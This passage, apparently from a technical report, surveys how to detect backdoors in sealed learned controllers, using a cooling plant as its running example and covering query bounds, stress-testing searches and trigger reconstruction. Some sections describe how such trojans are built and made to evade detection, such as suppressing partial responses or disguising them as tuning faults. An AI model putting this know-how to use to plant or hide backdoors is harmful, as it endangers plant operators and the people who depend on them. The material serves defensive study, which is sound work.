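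*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds triggers of this type. It defines the trigger as a logical formula over a sequence of readings that the controller cannot influence, such as the requests arriving at a cloud service or the available network bandwidth. The cooling plant's controller likewise cannot influence the weather. This makes testing easier, because the tester can set any weather in a rollout without having to steer the plant into a particular state through the controller's own commands.

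Some triggers may depend only on the order of a few recognisable events, such as a compressor restart, a sensor dropout and a switch to night mode. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* introduces the sequence covering array for testing such orders. Kuhn (2023) defines this as a table in which each row puts the same events in a different order, and every possible ordering of any t of them occurs in at least one row. Kuhn recommends measuring coverage of order as well as input values.

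Few queries are needed to hit a trigger that consists of three events in a particular order. Ten events have 720 ordered triples, and a random ordering of all ten has a one in six chance of containing any given triple in the right order. About 18 random orderings are therefore enough to detect a given triple with 95% probability, and 53 cover all 720 with the same probability. Even at an hour per run, 53 runs take about two days on the real device. This only works if the trigger's events are on the tester's list and their exact timing doesn't matter.

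### A tester who learns from earlier answers

So far, the tester has drawn every query without looking at the previous answers. An adaptive tester uses those answers to choose the next query, which could conceivably get around the 1/ε barrier. Srivastava proves a limit for each kind of tester.

The passive result compares a clean controller with a trojaned one that behaves identically outside the trigger. The trigger has probability ε in the test and probability δ in service, where δ may be much larger because the attacker can send the trigger on purpose. L is the increase in the controller's average loss when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester has to estimate the average loss in service. For any way of making this estimate from m independent queries, the expected error for at least one of the two controllers is no smaller than

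$$
\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.
$$

The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose both controllers receive the same m queries. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no query hits the trigger and the two records are identical, so the tester cannot tell the controllers apart. Their true losses differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for at least one of the controllers. Averaged over the two, the tester therefore makes an error that large at least half the time. Multiplying (1 − ε)^m, δL/2 and 1/2 gives the bound.

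A full day of queries on the device has only about a 0.14% chance of hitting the six-reading trigger in the cooling plant. If the attacker would hold the trigger for an hour a day in service, and L is 1, the bound is a quarter of an hour of harmful operation per day. This bound is lenient, because there is either no harmful operation or an hour of it each day, and the safest guess, half an hour, is wrong by half an hour in either case.

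For adaptive testers, who use earlier answers to choose the next query, Srivastava uses a trigger for which those answers don't help. A hash function (a formula that scrambles its input) assigns every possible query a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger is the set of queries whose number is below ε. The attacker picks the function at random from a family in which the numbers of any m different queries behave like independent random draws. Earlier answers therefore contain no information about the number of a new query, which hits the trigger with probability ε however the tester chooses it. The chance of any hit in m queries is at most mε. Until a query hits, the controller's answers are the same as a clean controller's.

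That argument gives a slightly sharper result than the preprint states. If each new query misses with probability 1 − ε regardless of the past, and the tester never repeats a query, then all m queries miss with probability exactly (1 − ε)^m. Adaptive testing is therefore exactly as likely to hit this kind of trigger as independent sampling.

The adaptive theorem gives a lower bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε) on the worst-case error in the estimated loss. For the six-reading trigger, this bound is a third of a millisecond of harmful operation per day, which is negligible. It is so small because a hash trigger chosen independently of the plant also has an average probability of only ε in service. Srivastava gets a large gap between testing and service only by giving the deployment side secret information and adding cryptographic assumptions. A real attacker has such information, since they know the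 trigger, so the limit on hits seems more relevant to a plant operator than the error bound.

Whether either limit applies to a real trojan depends on the structure of its trigger. The hash trigger is an extreme case because the inputs that set it off are scattered through the whole input space, and a query right next to one is no more likely to be a hit than any other. Training a network on examples rarely produces such a trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that the construction is a worst case, doesn't claim that typical trained models contain such triggers, and leaves open whether adaptive testers can do better against more ordinary ones.

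A trigger with a simple shape can still be hard to find. If the trigger is one of the 20^k boxes above and the controller's output is normal everywhere outside it, any method needs almost 1/ε queries. To use fewer, the tester needs either a response that starts to change before the trigger is complete, or a good idea of where attackers put their triggers.

A trojan could take far fewer queries to find if it responds partially when only some of its trigger conditions are met. Suppose that the cooling plant's six-reading trojan slightly disturbs the commands as soon as any three of the six readings are in their windows. A random query causes this about once in 450 tries, so 1,300 queries are enough to see it with 95% probability. The tester can then hold that query fixed and vary the other seven readings one at a time, which takes 140 more queries. The total is under 1,500, compared with 190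 million without the partial response. The trojaned robot controller that Younesi and colleagues built did leak outside its trigger, which gives some reason to hope that others will too. Guided search tries to exploit such leaks.

Knowledge about likely triggers has already helped in testing sealed processors, at least in the laboratory. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a hardware trojan's author wants a trigger that ordinary programs almost never produce. A buyer can't see inside the processor, but can often find an open-source design with the same instruction set. *COVERT* ran benchmark programs on one such design and ranked its internal events by rarity. A language model then wrote test programs to provoke the rare events, and revised the programs that failed. The study covered 368 events and about 500 programs. On two other processors, treated as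 sealed, the programs activated more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events.

An operator could do something similar with a list of rare plant conditions, such as a restart in extreme heat or two sensors failing together. Hasan and colleagues measured coverage of events they had defined, so the 80% isn't a detection rate for trojans in general. Neural networks from competing vendors also have less in common than processors with the same instruction set. And an attacker who expects this list can choose a combination of readings that matches none of its conditions.

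### What a detailed answer is worth

A query can reveal more than whether it hit the trigger. The cooling plant's controller returns three numbers, and a tester who only checks whether they look dangerous discards most of the information in them. Using the rest might reduce the number of queries needed.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, a preprint, study this question for image classifiers. Their tester looks for any trigger that works often enough, whether or not it is the one the attacker planted. The tester draws candidate triggers independently and tries each on several images, because a candidate may work on some images and fail on others. If a fraction ρ of candidates works, and every candidate's success rate is at least g away from the required threshold, the following numbers keep the probability of failure at or below η:

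$$
L_c = \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{\rho} \text{ candidates}, \qquad r = \frac{\ln(4L_c/\eta)}{2g^2} \text{ trials of each.}
$$

The first number comes from the basic rule, increased slightly to allow for the second source of error. For ρ of 1 in 8,000, η of 0.05 and g of 0.1, it is about 29,500 candidates, and each needs 734 trials. That makes almost 22 million queries, compared with 24,000 under the basic rule. The extra queries are needed to establish that a trigger works reliably, for example in most weather, because a single activation could be a fluke. This total is an upper limit for a simple procedure. A sensible tester would repeat only the candidates that made the controller behave oddly the first time.

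Hwang and Seok's main result concerns adaptive testers. They construct two families of H possible trojaned models. The tester knows the whole family but not which member it is testing. Each of H candidate triggers works on exactly one model. A query returns one of five labels, one of which means that the trigger worked.

The two families match on the usual summary statistics. Every trigger succeeds on its corresponding model in both families, and each query returns each label for as many models in one family as in the other. But for H ≥ 12, the best possible tester needs log₂(2H/3) queries in the worst case for the first family and H/3 − 1 for the second. If the tester learns only whether the trigger worked, both families take H − 1 queries.

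| Possible models (H) | Fast family, full labels | Slow family, full labels | Either family, yes/no answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The difference comes from which models return which label. For H = 48, the hard part is telling 32 of the models apart. In the fast family, each of the first five queries reveals one binary digit of the model's number, and five digits are enough to identify it. In the slow family, the first query also splits the 32 models in half, but later queries make nearly the same split again. Because each query has only a yes/no answer, in the worst case each later query eliminates just one more model until one is left.

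Allowing a 5% chance of failure barely reduces the number of queries needed, which becomes 5, 15 and 45 for H = 48. The gap also remains when the tester doesn't have to identify the exact model. In a variant where two triggers work on each model, the best tester needs 4, 8 and 23 queries.

More detailed outputs never increase the number of queries the best possible tester needs, because it can ignore the extra detail. They may cut that number by a factor of nine, as in the fast family, or by only three, as in the slow one. A tester can't predict the reduction from how often triggers succeed or how varied the outputs are, because those figures are identical for both families. In Srivastava's construction, detailed outputs don't reduce the number of queries at all, because every output outside the trigger matches that of a clean controller.

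The paper also reports classifiers trained to behave like the two families, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All 6,048 responses matched the design, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 94.5%. This proves that neural networks can have these properties, but not that trojaned networks usually do, since these networks were deliberately trained to give every response. An operator also won't have a list of 48 models that is certain to include the right one, so the figures of 5 and 15 aren't estimates for a plant.

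A second experiment comes closer to an operator's situation. Hwang and Seok ran one adaptive search on classifiers with three published kinds of trojan, each triggered by a small pattern of white pixels. The largest budget was 32,768 queries, and testing each candidate pattern took 96, so the search could try at most 341 patterns. Against BadNet, the simplest of the three attacks, it found a working trigger in 87% of trials with yes/no answers and 89% with full labels. Against GRASP, which is designed to resist this kind of search, it found one in about 8% of trials, and full labels didn't help. Hwang and Seok call these results descriptive because they had developed the search on the same models.

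The search never succeeded against the third attack, BELT+. Its training data included 3,000 correctly labeled images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing, which taught the network to ignore incomplete triggers. An attacker could probably do the same to the cooling plant's controller by training it to behave normally whenever any of the six readings is outside its window. That would remove the partial response that reduced the search to under 1,500 queries, and the tester would again need 190 million.

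## Searching simulated rollouts for a trigger

In a guided search, the tester uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next one, looking for the conditions that make the controller perform worst, which should include a trigger. For the cooling plant, a program searches over the weather, the heat load and any sensor errors.

### Stress testing for ordinary failures

Aviation engineers were already searching for ordinary failures in this way. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for the most likely ways that simulated aircraft would nearly collide despite prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. Their search controls the disturbances, which can be any random influence on the surroundings, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop that requires no knowledge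 of how the system under test works inside. A program called the solver picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, the system responds, and the solver receives a score.

Unlike random testing, this search is guided by a score. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives the usual version. The solver receives no penalty for a run that ends in failure. If the run ends safely, the penalty is the miss distance, which measures how far the system stayed from failing, so the solver can learn from near misses. The score also favors likely disturbances over rare ones, because engineers want to fix the failures that will happen in practice.

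That preference for likely disturbances makes trojans harder to find. An attacker chooses a trigger partly because it is unlikely, so the score would steer the solver away from it. The two trojan searches below score only the damage. An operator could still run a second search that favours likely disturbances, to look for triggers the plant might reach by itself.

### The trojans used as targets

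Both searches use trojans from *BACKDOORL*, in which Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) attacked agents in two-player games between simulated bodies. In one game, the players start face to face and each tries to reach the finish line behind the other. The players are either "ants" with four legs and eight joints or "humanoids" with 17 joints. The trigger is something the opponent does, which in the main tests was standing still for a while.

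Wang and colleagues built each trojan in three steps. First, they trained a policy to lose as fast as possible by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every step it stayed in the game. They then wrote a program that followed a winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards, and recorded its games. Finally, they trained a single network with memory to imitate the recordings. In the ant race, a normal agent won 51.0% of its games, while the trojaned agent won 49.9% without the trigger and 23.8% with it. In the humanoid race, the trigger cut the trojaned agent's win rate from 47.1% to 9.9%.

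The trojans lose quickly because the network's memory of the trigger fades. The humanoid's losing policy failed after about 54 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing lasted 110. Fast failure also makes the trigger easier to search for, which matters when applying the results to a plant.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, made the first attempt to detect these trojans. They trained a second network, the probing policy, to play against the suspect agent, which itself learned nothing during the test. Each game has two phases:

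- In the performing phase, the probing policy moves for 40 steps against an ant or 10 against a humanoid. At every step it earns the negative of the suspect's reward.
- In the observing phase, it stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's rewards. It then receives a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect collapsed and a penalty of 1,000 if it didn't.

For humanoids, a collapse means falling over. For ants, Guo and colleagues used a statistical threshold. Let $R$ be the suspect's total reward in the observing phase with the sign reversed, so that a high value is bad. The suspect has collapsed if

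$$
R \ge \operatorname{median}(R_{\text{ref}}) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}(R_{\text{ref}}).
$$

The reference values $R_{\text{ref}}$ come from 500 games against an opponent that does nothing, and MAD is the median distance of those values from their median. If the values follow a normal distribution, the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average.

A trigger that works from one starting situation may fail from another, so Guo and colleagues repeated the training with many random seeds, each of which fixes a different starting situation. They flagged an agent if at least one training run found a trigger. This rule correctly classified all 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents for each game.

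Single runs were much less reliable. In the worst cases, only 11.6% of runs against ants and 36.6% of runs against humanoids found a trigger within 2,000 training iterations. If runs are independent, it takes 25 to reach a 95% chance of detection at the lower rate. Guo and colleagues needed about six hours for 2,500 iterations on one graphics card, so 25 runs of 2,000 iterations would take about five days. In another of their tests, three seeds were enough to catch all the trojans, so most were probably far easier to find than the worst case.

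### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree

Chen and colleagues dropped the probing policy and searched for the opponent's moves directly with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method well known from game-playing programs. The program builds a tree in which each node is a state of the simulation and each branch is a move by the opponent. It repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

1. Follow the existing branches from the starting state to a node at the edge of the tree.
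2. Pick a new move for the opponent. With probability $\omega$, draw it uniformly from all possible moves. Otherwise, draw it from the region around the best move tried so far at that node.
3. Simulate the move, the suspect's response and the rest of the sequence, up to a fixed depth $T$.
4. Score the sequence by the suspect's reward with the sign reversed, so that the worst performance gets the highest score.
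5. Pass the score back up the tree.

The region in step 2 is a Voronoi cell, the set of moves closer to one tried move than to any other tried move. Suppose the opponent in the cooling plant has tried four combinations of outdoor temperature and heat load, and the water got warmest after a rise of 2 °C and 10% more load. The next combination usually comes from the cell around that combination. Each new trial divides the cells further, so the search samples more finely where the controller did badly. The occasional uniform draw keeps it from getting stuck there.

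Step 5 uses the rule

$$
\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),
$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated value of the opponent's move $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $r_t^{(-)}$ is the reversed reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later steps slightly less weight. Taking the maximum instead of the average makes sense for an opponent who chooses the entire sequence. If 99 continuations of a move are harmless and one is disastrous, the move is valuable. The drawback is that the maximum also rewards luck when the simulation contains random noise. The program therefore replays the highest-scoring sequences and accepts only those that reliably cause the failure.

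The definition of failure depends on the task. For ants and humanoids, Chen and colleagues used nearly the same criteria as PolicyCleanse. They also tested a simulated mobile network, where the suspect controller assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. One malicious phone activates the trojan by reporting a particular sequence of signal measurements, and the search succeeds if another phone loses a previously stable connection.

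### Detection rates and what they depend on

Each method ran from 500 random seeds with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. A method's detection rate is the share of seeds for which it found at least one working trigger. Chen and colleagues divided the network trojans into three groups by how readily they responded to their trigger.

| Target | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
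| Humanoid | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Ant | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, most responsive | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, moderately responsive | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Network, least responsive | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

Tree search did best on four of the five targets and almost tied on the fifth. For ants, the trained probe was no better than random moves, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the ant's limited range of motion.

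The random column also gives a rough idea of how rare the triggers were. A 3% success rate over 1,000 episodes corresponds to one hit in about 33,000 episodes. The same calculation gives one in 66,000 for the least responsive network trojans and one in 1,100 for the ants. All of these are easier to hit than the cooling plant's four-reading trigger, which takes 160,000 random queries on average, and its six-reading trigger, which takes 64 million. The rates are averages over ten trojans per environment, so individual triggers may have been rarer. But the experiments don't show that tree search can find a trigger as rare as one in 64 million.

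Chen and colleagues also counted simulation steps per trigger found. For humanoids, Plan2Cleanse took 46 steps and PolicyCleanse 765; for ants, they took 384 and 1,296. The figure of 46 is surprisingly low, because the search uses ten-step sequences for humanoids and 46 steps cover fewer than five of them. Once the search finds one trigger, it may quickly find many similar ones, which would lower the average. Finding the first trigger could take far more steps, and an operator should plan for that number instead.

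It isn't entirely clear why the tree search does so well. In one experiment, the agent's reward was zero until the end of the game, when it received 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This gave the search no gradual signal to follow, yet its detection rates for ants and humanoids stayed close to 1. Part of its advantage may come from how it samples moves. Random search draws a new move at every step, so it rarely holds a posture, whereas the tree search draws repeatedly from small cells, which could produce steadier movements. If so, a random search with smooth sequences would be a fairer comparison, and probably an easy improvement for anybody testing a plant.

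A trained opponent sometimes beats tree search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those tree search found, and it found them more efficiently. These were ordinary driving failures, and which method does better may depend on the problem. Both methods need the same simulator, so an operator who has one can try both.

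A failed search can be repeated from another seed. If each search finds a trigger 73.5% of the time, three independent searches would find one 98% of the time. However, a trojan that one search misses is probably harder than average to find, so the true figure is likely lower.

Chen and colleagues also ran the full procedure on clean agents in every environment and found no triggers. In a separate test with noisy rewards, they recorded no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. By the 3/m rule for random tests, the true rate could still be as high as three false alarms per 100,000 episodes, which would mean up to a 3% chance of a false alarm in a search of 1,000 episodes.

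The ant threshold of four standard deviations is strict for one game, but a search keeps the worst score from up to 1,000. If scores are normally distributed, the worst would cross the threshold by luck in about 3% of searches. Replaying the sequence removes most of these flukes. A better threshold would come from running the whole search on several controllers known to be clean and recording the worst score for each.

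### Applying the search to a plant

Neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse was tested on a process-plant controller. The mobile network is the nearest case because its controller turns measurements into settings, but it has nothing comparable to the cooling plant's 20 tonnes of slowly warming water. The adaptation below is therefore a proposal, and its detection rate on plant controllers is unknown.

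The opponent in the cooling plant can make three kinds of moves:

- It can change the disturbances, such as outdoor temperature, humidity and the heat from the data hall.
- It can change setpoints, such as the target temperature of the chilled water.
- It can falsify sensor values, so that the controller receives a reading that differs from the simulated plant's true state.

The sensor values that the opponent can report need limits. If it can report any water temperature, the search will soon find that a controller cools too little when its sensor reads 5 °C too low. Every controller has that weakness, so finding it doesn't help detect a trojan. A tester might run one search that allows errors no larger than the sensor's stated accuracy, and another that allows larger errors only in readings that shouldn't affect the command much.

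The sequences also have to be short enough to search. If the opponent sets six values every second, an hour-long rollout involves 21,600 numbers. Holding each value for a minute reduces that to 360 and lets the plant respond before the next move. But the search would then miss triggers that require faster changes, so the tester may want to repeat it with shorter holds. With a plant model that takes a millisecond per step, 1,000 one-hour rollouts take about an hour of computing.

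Voronoi cells depend on a measure of distance between moves, which is awkward to define when one number is in degrees and another in kilowatts. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection to an older search method that measures distances between states with mixed types and scales. The obvious remedy is to divide each input by its normal range. Even after scaling, a trigger with a very narrow window on one input can occupy a tiny part of its cell.

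The cooling plant's score could be the highest water temperature reached minus the permitted limit. If the water stayed below the limit, the score would be negative and its size would be the remaining margin, like the miss distance in aviation. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) includes an optional term for ranking the runs that don't fail, which a plant engineer could use to favour states that usually precede trouble, such as high refrigerant pressure.

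The starting state affects how visible the damage is. In the mobile network, trojans were easiest to detect when the phones were far from the base station, because the strong signal near it masked the effect. With distant phones, Plan2Cleanse found triggers in 72% of searches and PolicyCleanse in 40%. The equivalent for a cooling plant is a hot afternoon with one chiller out of service, when a wrong command has consequences within minutes. Starting rollouts in that state should make harm easier to see, although a clean controller will also fail more often.

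If a sealed software copy can't restore saved states, the tester can use Lee and colleagues' version of tree search for simulators with hidden states, which controls only the seeds of the random-number generator. Restarting the run and repeating the same seeds returns the simulation to the same point, and also restores the controller's memory if the controller starts from a known state. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so Voronoi cells can no longer be used to narrow the search. A tester who can set the disturbances directly would do better to restart the run and replay the disturbances instead of the seeds.

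### Slow damage and sharp triggers

A search can only detect damage that affects the score before the rollout ends. Guo and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the observing phase, and detection improved as the phase lengthened, up to 50 steps. They also built an attack against their own method. It repeatedly adjusted how quickly the trojan made the agent lose and ran PolicyCleanse on the result until the search missed the trojan, which took 10 to 13 rounds per game. The new trojans took 14% to 59% more steps to make the agent lose.

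Guo and colleagues point out that these trojans were also much less effective, and argue that a slow failure gives people time to intervene, so they doubt that an attacker would have much reason to use them. This is fairly persuasive for a wrestling match that lasts a few seconds, but in a plant, slow damage can be the attacker's aim. If the compressor in the cooling plant stops, the water warms by 5 °C and crosses its limit in about seven minutes, so a one-hour rollout would show the failure. A trojan that warms the water by 1 °C an hour would take five hours to reach the same limit. One that starts and stops the compressor too often could wear it out over months, and may not affect the water temperature at all.

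The tester can address some of this by scoring the cause of the damage instead of waiting for the damage. The score could be the number of compressor starts. It could also be the difference between the controller's commands and those the plant's old rule-based controller would give in the same situation, which could reveal the slow-warming trojan within minutes. Chen and colleagues allow for such custom scores. But the operator has to think of each type of damage beforehand, and a learned controller should sometimes depart from the old one, since it was bought to improve on it.

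A guided search also relies on the trojan responding partially to an incomplete trigger, and the trojans from Wang and colleagues probably do. In the ant race, the trojaned agent won 40.9% of its games with a 5-step trigger, 31.7% with 10 steps, and 16.5% with 30. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the agent for each length. If they didn't, the trojan responds a little to a short version of its trigger and more to a longer one. Some of these trojans were also very easy to set off. Guo and colleagues found that the trojaned humanoids in a sumo game often failed when the opponent did anything unusual, even before the probing policy had learned anything.

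Some other trained trojans also change a policy's behavior when no trigger is present. According to *BehaviorGuard* (2026), trojaned policies tend to choose their actions with slightly different frequencies than clean policies do. The paper leaves continuous outputs, such as pump speeds, to future work.

A trojan can also be hand-written code rather than a trained response. Wang and colleagues first wrote a program that switched explicitly between winning and losing, and it behaved as they wanted. They replaced it with a network because a buyer who examined the program would notice the switch. The buyer of a sealed controller can't examine its code, so a dishonest vendor can add a few lines that check six readings and stop the pumps if all are in their windows. Such a trojan gives no partial response when only some readings match, so guided search has little advantage over random testing.

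*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. On what they call hard-coded attacks, PolicyCleanse scored close to 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score measures flagging individual moments during operation rather than finding a trigger before installation, so the result doesn't transfer directly. Both guided searches also did worst against the least responsive group of Chen and colleagues' network trojans, which points to the same conclusion.

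### Telling a trojan from an ordinary weakness

Suppose the search returns a rollout in which the cooling plant's controller slows the pump almost to a stop and the water overheats. The cause may be a trojan or an ordinary weakness in the controller.

Clean agents have weaknesses that a search can find. Wang and colleagues adapted their method for training losing policies from Adam Gleave and colleagues, who kept a normal agent fixed and trained an opponent that quickly beat it. PolicyCleanse uses almost the same procedure as Gleave's, but Guo and colleagues found no triggers in their clean agents. They take this as evidence that the triggers in the trojaned agents weren't natural weaknesses. They may have found none partly because their probing policy had to stop after 10 or 40 steps, which gave a clean agent time to recover. The evidence is good for those games, but another vendor's clean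 controller may recover less well.

Chen and colleagues compared the triggers they found with the ones they had planted. By one measure, the found sequences were 20% to 31% closer to the true trigger than sequences from a clean agent were. This suggests the search found something related to the trojan, though not an exact copy of the trigger. Operators can't make this comparison because they don't know the true trigger.

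Several other checks are available with black-box access.

The operator can first check whether any controller could have prevented the failure. According to Lee and colleagues, severe enough disturbances can almost always cause a failure, as when an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. Their differential version of stress testing runs two simulators in parallel and looks for scenarios in which one system fails and a baseline system doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The cooling plant's old rule-based controller could be the baseline. If it also lets the water overheat, the plant probably lacks the cooling capacity, and the rollout is weak evidence of a trojan.

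If the baseline avoids the failure, the operator can simplify the rollout by returning one input at a time to its normal value and checking whether the failure remains. A failure that occurs only at 45 °C outdoors and full heat load has an obvious physical explanation. One that occurs only when humidity is between 41% and 46% and compressor power is in a similarly narrow band, regardless of temperature and load, is hard to explain without a trojan.

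The edge of the failure region can also help distinguish a trojan from an ordinary weakness. Ordinary weaknesses often get worse gradually as conditions become more difficult, whereas a trojan switches on with a small change in one reading. This test can err in both directions, because a trained trojan may also affect commands outside its trigger, and a clean controller may change its commands abruptly, for example when it starts a second chiller.

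If the attacker wanted the pump to stop, the same trigger should produce similar commands from different starting states. An unintended weakness is more likely to depend on the details of one situation. But the starting state can also affect whether a trojan activates, which is why Guo and colleagues used many seeds.

Finally, the operator can run the sequence on shadow models it has trained without trojans for the same plant. If they also fail, the cause is probably the task or the training method. If none of ten fails, a shared weakness becomes unlikely, but the suspect controller may still have a flaw specific to its training run.

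A trojan is unlikely to begin with, so it can remain unlikely even after the search finds a failure. As an illustration, if one controller in 1,000 contains a trojan, and the search finds a failure in 90% of trojaned controllers and 5% of clean ones, then the probability of a trojan after a hit is 1.8%. If the follow-up checks give a result that is 50 times as likely for a trojan as for a weakness, the probability rises to 47%. That would justify refusing the controller and questioning the vendor, but not publicly accusing the vendor of sabotage.

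An attacker who knows these checks can design the trojan to resemble a weakness. The trigger could combine very hot weather, nearly full load and one slightly unusual reading, and the harmful commands could set the pump speed 20% too low instead of stopping the pump. The operator might well find this failure, because the search starts from hot afternoons, but would then have good reason to report it to the vendor as a tuning problem.

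## Judging a controller from its input-output pairs

A guided search looks for damage, so it can miss a trojan whose harm builds slowly or takes a form the operator didn't foresee. The controller's outputs may still reveal it. A tester can try to reconstruct the trigger from how the outputs change when the inputs are altered, or compare the outputs with those of controllers known to be clean or trojaned. Once the plant is running, the operator can also watch for unfamiliar commands.

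### Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Researchers developed trigger reconstruction for image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign. The attacker picks a target class, and the trigger is a change to the picture that sends almost any picture to that class. For a trigger that covers part of the picture, the altered picture is

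$$
x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,
$$

where $x$ is the original, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, and the mask $m$ is 1 for pixels that the trigger overwrites and 0 elsewhere. The tester takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest mask and pattern that turn other pictures into that class. In a clean classifier, every class should need a fairly large change. In a trojaned one, the target class needs a suspiciously small change.

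Without the weights, a black-box tester can't calculate how to adjust each pixel and has to find out by trial. The label "black-box" isn't always accurate. *DeepInspect* (2019) claims to be black-box, but *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) points out that DeepInspect needs the classifier's parameters to train a second network that generates triggers.

In *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (2021), Dong, Yang and colleagues introduced B3D, which does not need the network's parameters. It uses natural evolution strategies, trying many random variations of the current trigger, measuring how each one changes the classifier's probability for the suspected class, and moving towards the variations that raised it. B3D therefore needs the probability of each class as well as the winning label. They tested it on hundreds of networks.

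AEVA needs only the label that the classifier outputs for each picture. Because a small change to a picture gives no information unless the label changes, AEVA first moves each picture to the boundary where its label is about to change. Small random changes there produce a mixture of labels, from which AEVA estimates the direction that leads into the suspected class. It uses this direction to find a small change that moves the picture into that class, then measures how the change is distributed across pixels. The change spreads over many pixels for an ordinary class, but for a trojan's target class it often concentrates in the few pixels where the trigger sits, producing a sharp peak.

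AEVA needs more than one picture per class, because 47% of the peaks for a trojaned class fell within the range for clean classes. If the pictures are independent, the chance that six peaks all fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. AEVA therefore keeps the highest peak for each class and looks for outliers with the same kind of median-based threshold that PolicyCleanse used for ants.

Guo, Li and Liu tested AEVA on 240 trojaned and 240 clean networks for each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it classified 91.7% of the trojaned networks and 95.4% of the clean ones correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 96.7% and 99.2%. AEVA performs poorly on large triggers and on trojans with many target classes, because when several of ten classes are outliers, they no longer stand out.

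The method also needs many queries, because it uses 200 samples for each estimate of a direction and 40 pictures from each class. With ten classes, making just one estimate per picture and suspected class takes 720,000 queries. The cooling plant's device would need more than eight days to answer them, while a software copy would need 72 seconds.

REStore, which Le Roux, Kallas and Furon published in 2024, applies rare-event simulation, a family of techniques for producing events that plain sampling almost never would. A common version draws 1,000 random candidates, keeps the best 100, makes slightly altered copies until there are 1,000 again, and repeats. With about 6,000 evaluations, six rounds reach candidates that random sampling would find once in a million tries. This only works if a candidate that is halfway to a trigger scores better than one that isn't. According to Hwang and Seok,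 REStore includes a setting in which the tester sees only labels, where the score could be the share of pictures that change class.

The later method in *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) outperformed B3D and AEVA on the same networks. It needs class probabilities, as B3D does, so it can't replace AEVA for a tester who sees only labels. It uses simulated annealing, starting with a random trigger and repeatedly making a small random change to it. It always keeps an improvement, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. Accepting worse triggers early on helps it escape from triggers that no small change would improve.

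To measure improvement, the program needs something smoother than the share of pictures that reach the target class, because most small changes flip no labels at all. It uses

$$
\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},
$$

where $b$ is the number of pictures, $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the score reacts. With 32 pictures and 10,000 steps, a search takes about 320,000 queries per class, or 3.2 million for ten classes. At the cooling plant's pace that is 37 days on the device, or about five minutes on a software copy.

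DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, flags a network if any trigger scores above 95%, so it doesn't have to compare classes. The paper reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. DeBackdoor scored 1.0 on most attacks, including those with triggers that slightly bend the whole picture, on which AEVA scored close to 0.5.

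The method did worse on handwritten digits with patch triggers, where its AUROC was 0.9. Some patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, which is enough to redraw the digit, so the search also found "triggers" in clean networks, mostly by turning other digits into an 8. In another test, the method's lowest detection rate was 74%, with 4% false alarms. The tester also has to describe the possible kinds of trigger beforehand. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack.

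### Why the methods transfer poorly

Research on trojans developed mainly around classifiers. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, limit their survey to image and video classification, partly because most of the literature concerns it. They also observe that a defence usually works well only when the attack fits its designers' assumptions.

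The cooling plant's controller returns three continuous speeds rather than classes, and the attacker's target could be a stopped pump, a fan at 70% or every speed multiplied by a factor. If a tester divided each speed's range into 20 bands and treated the resulting 60 bands as classes, the comparison that B3D and AEVA depend on would mean very little. A controller uses some bands every day and others only in extreme weather, so even a clean controller would have bands that are unusually easy or hard to reach.

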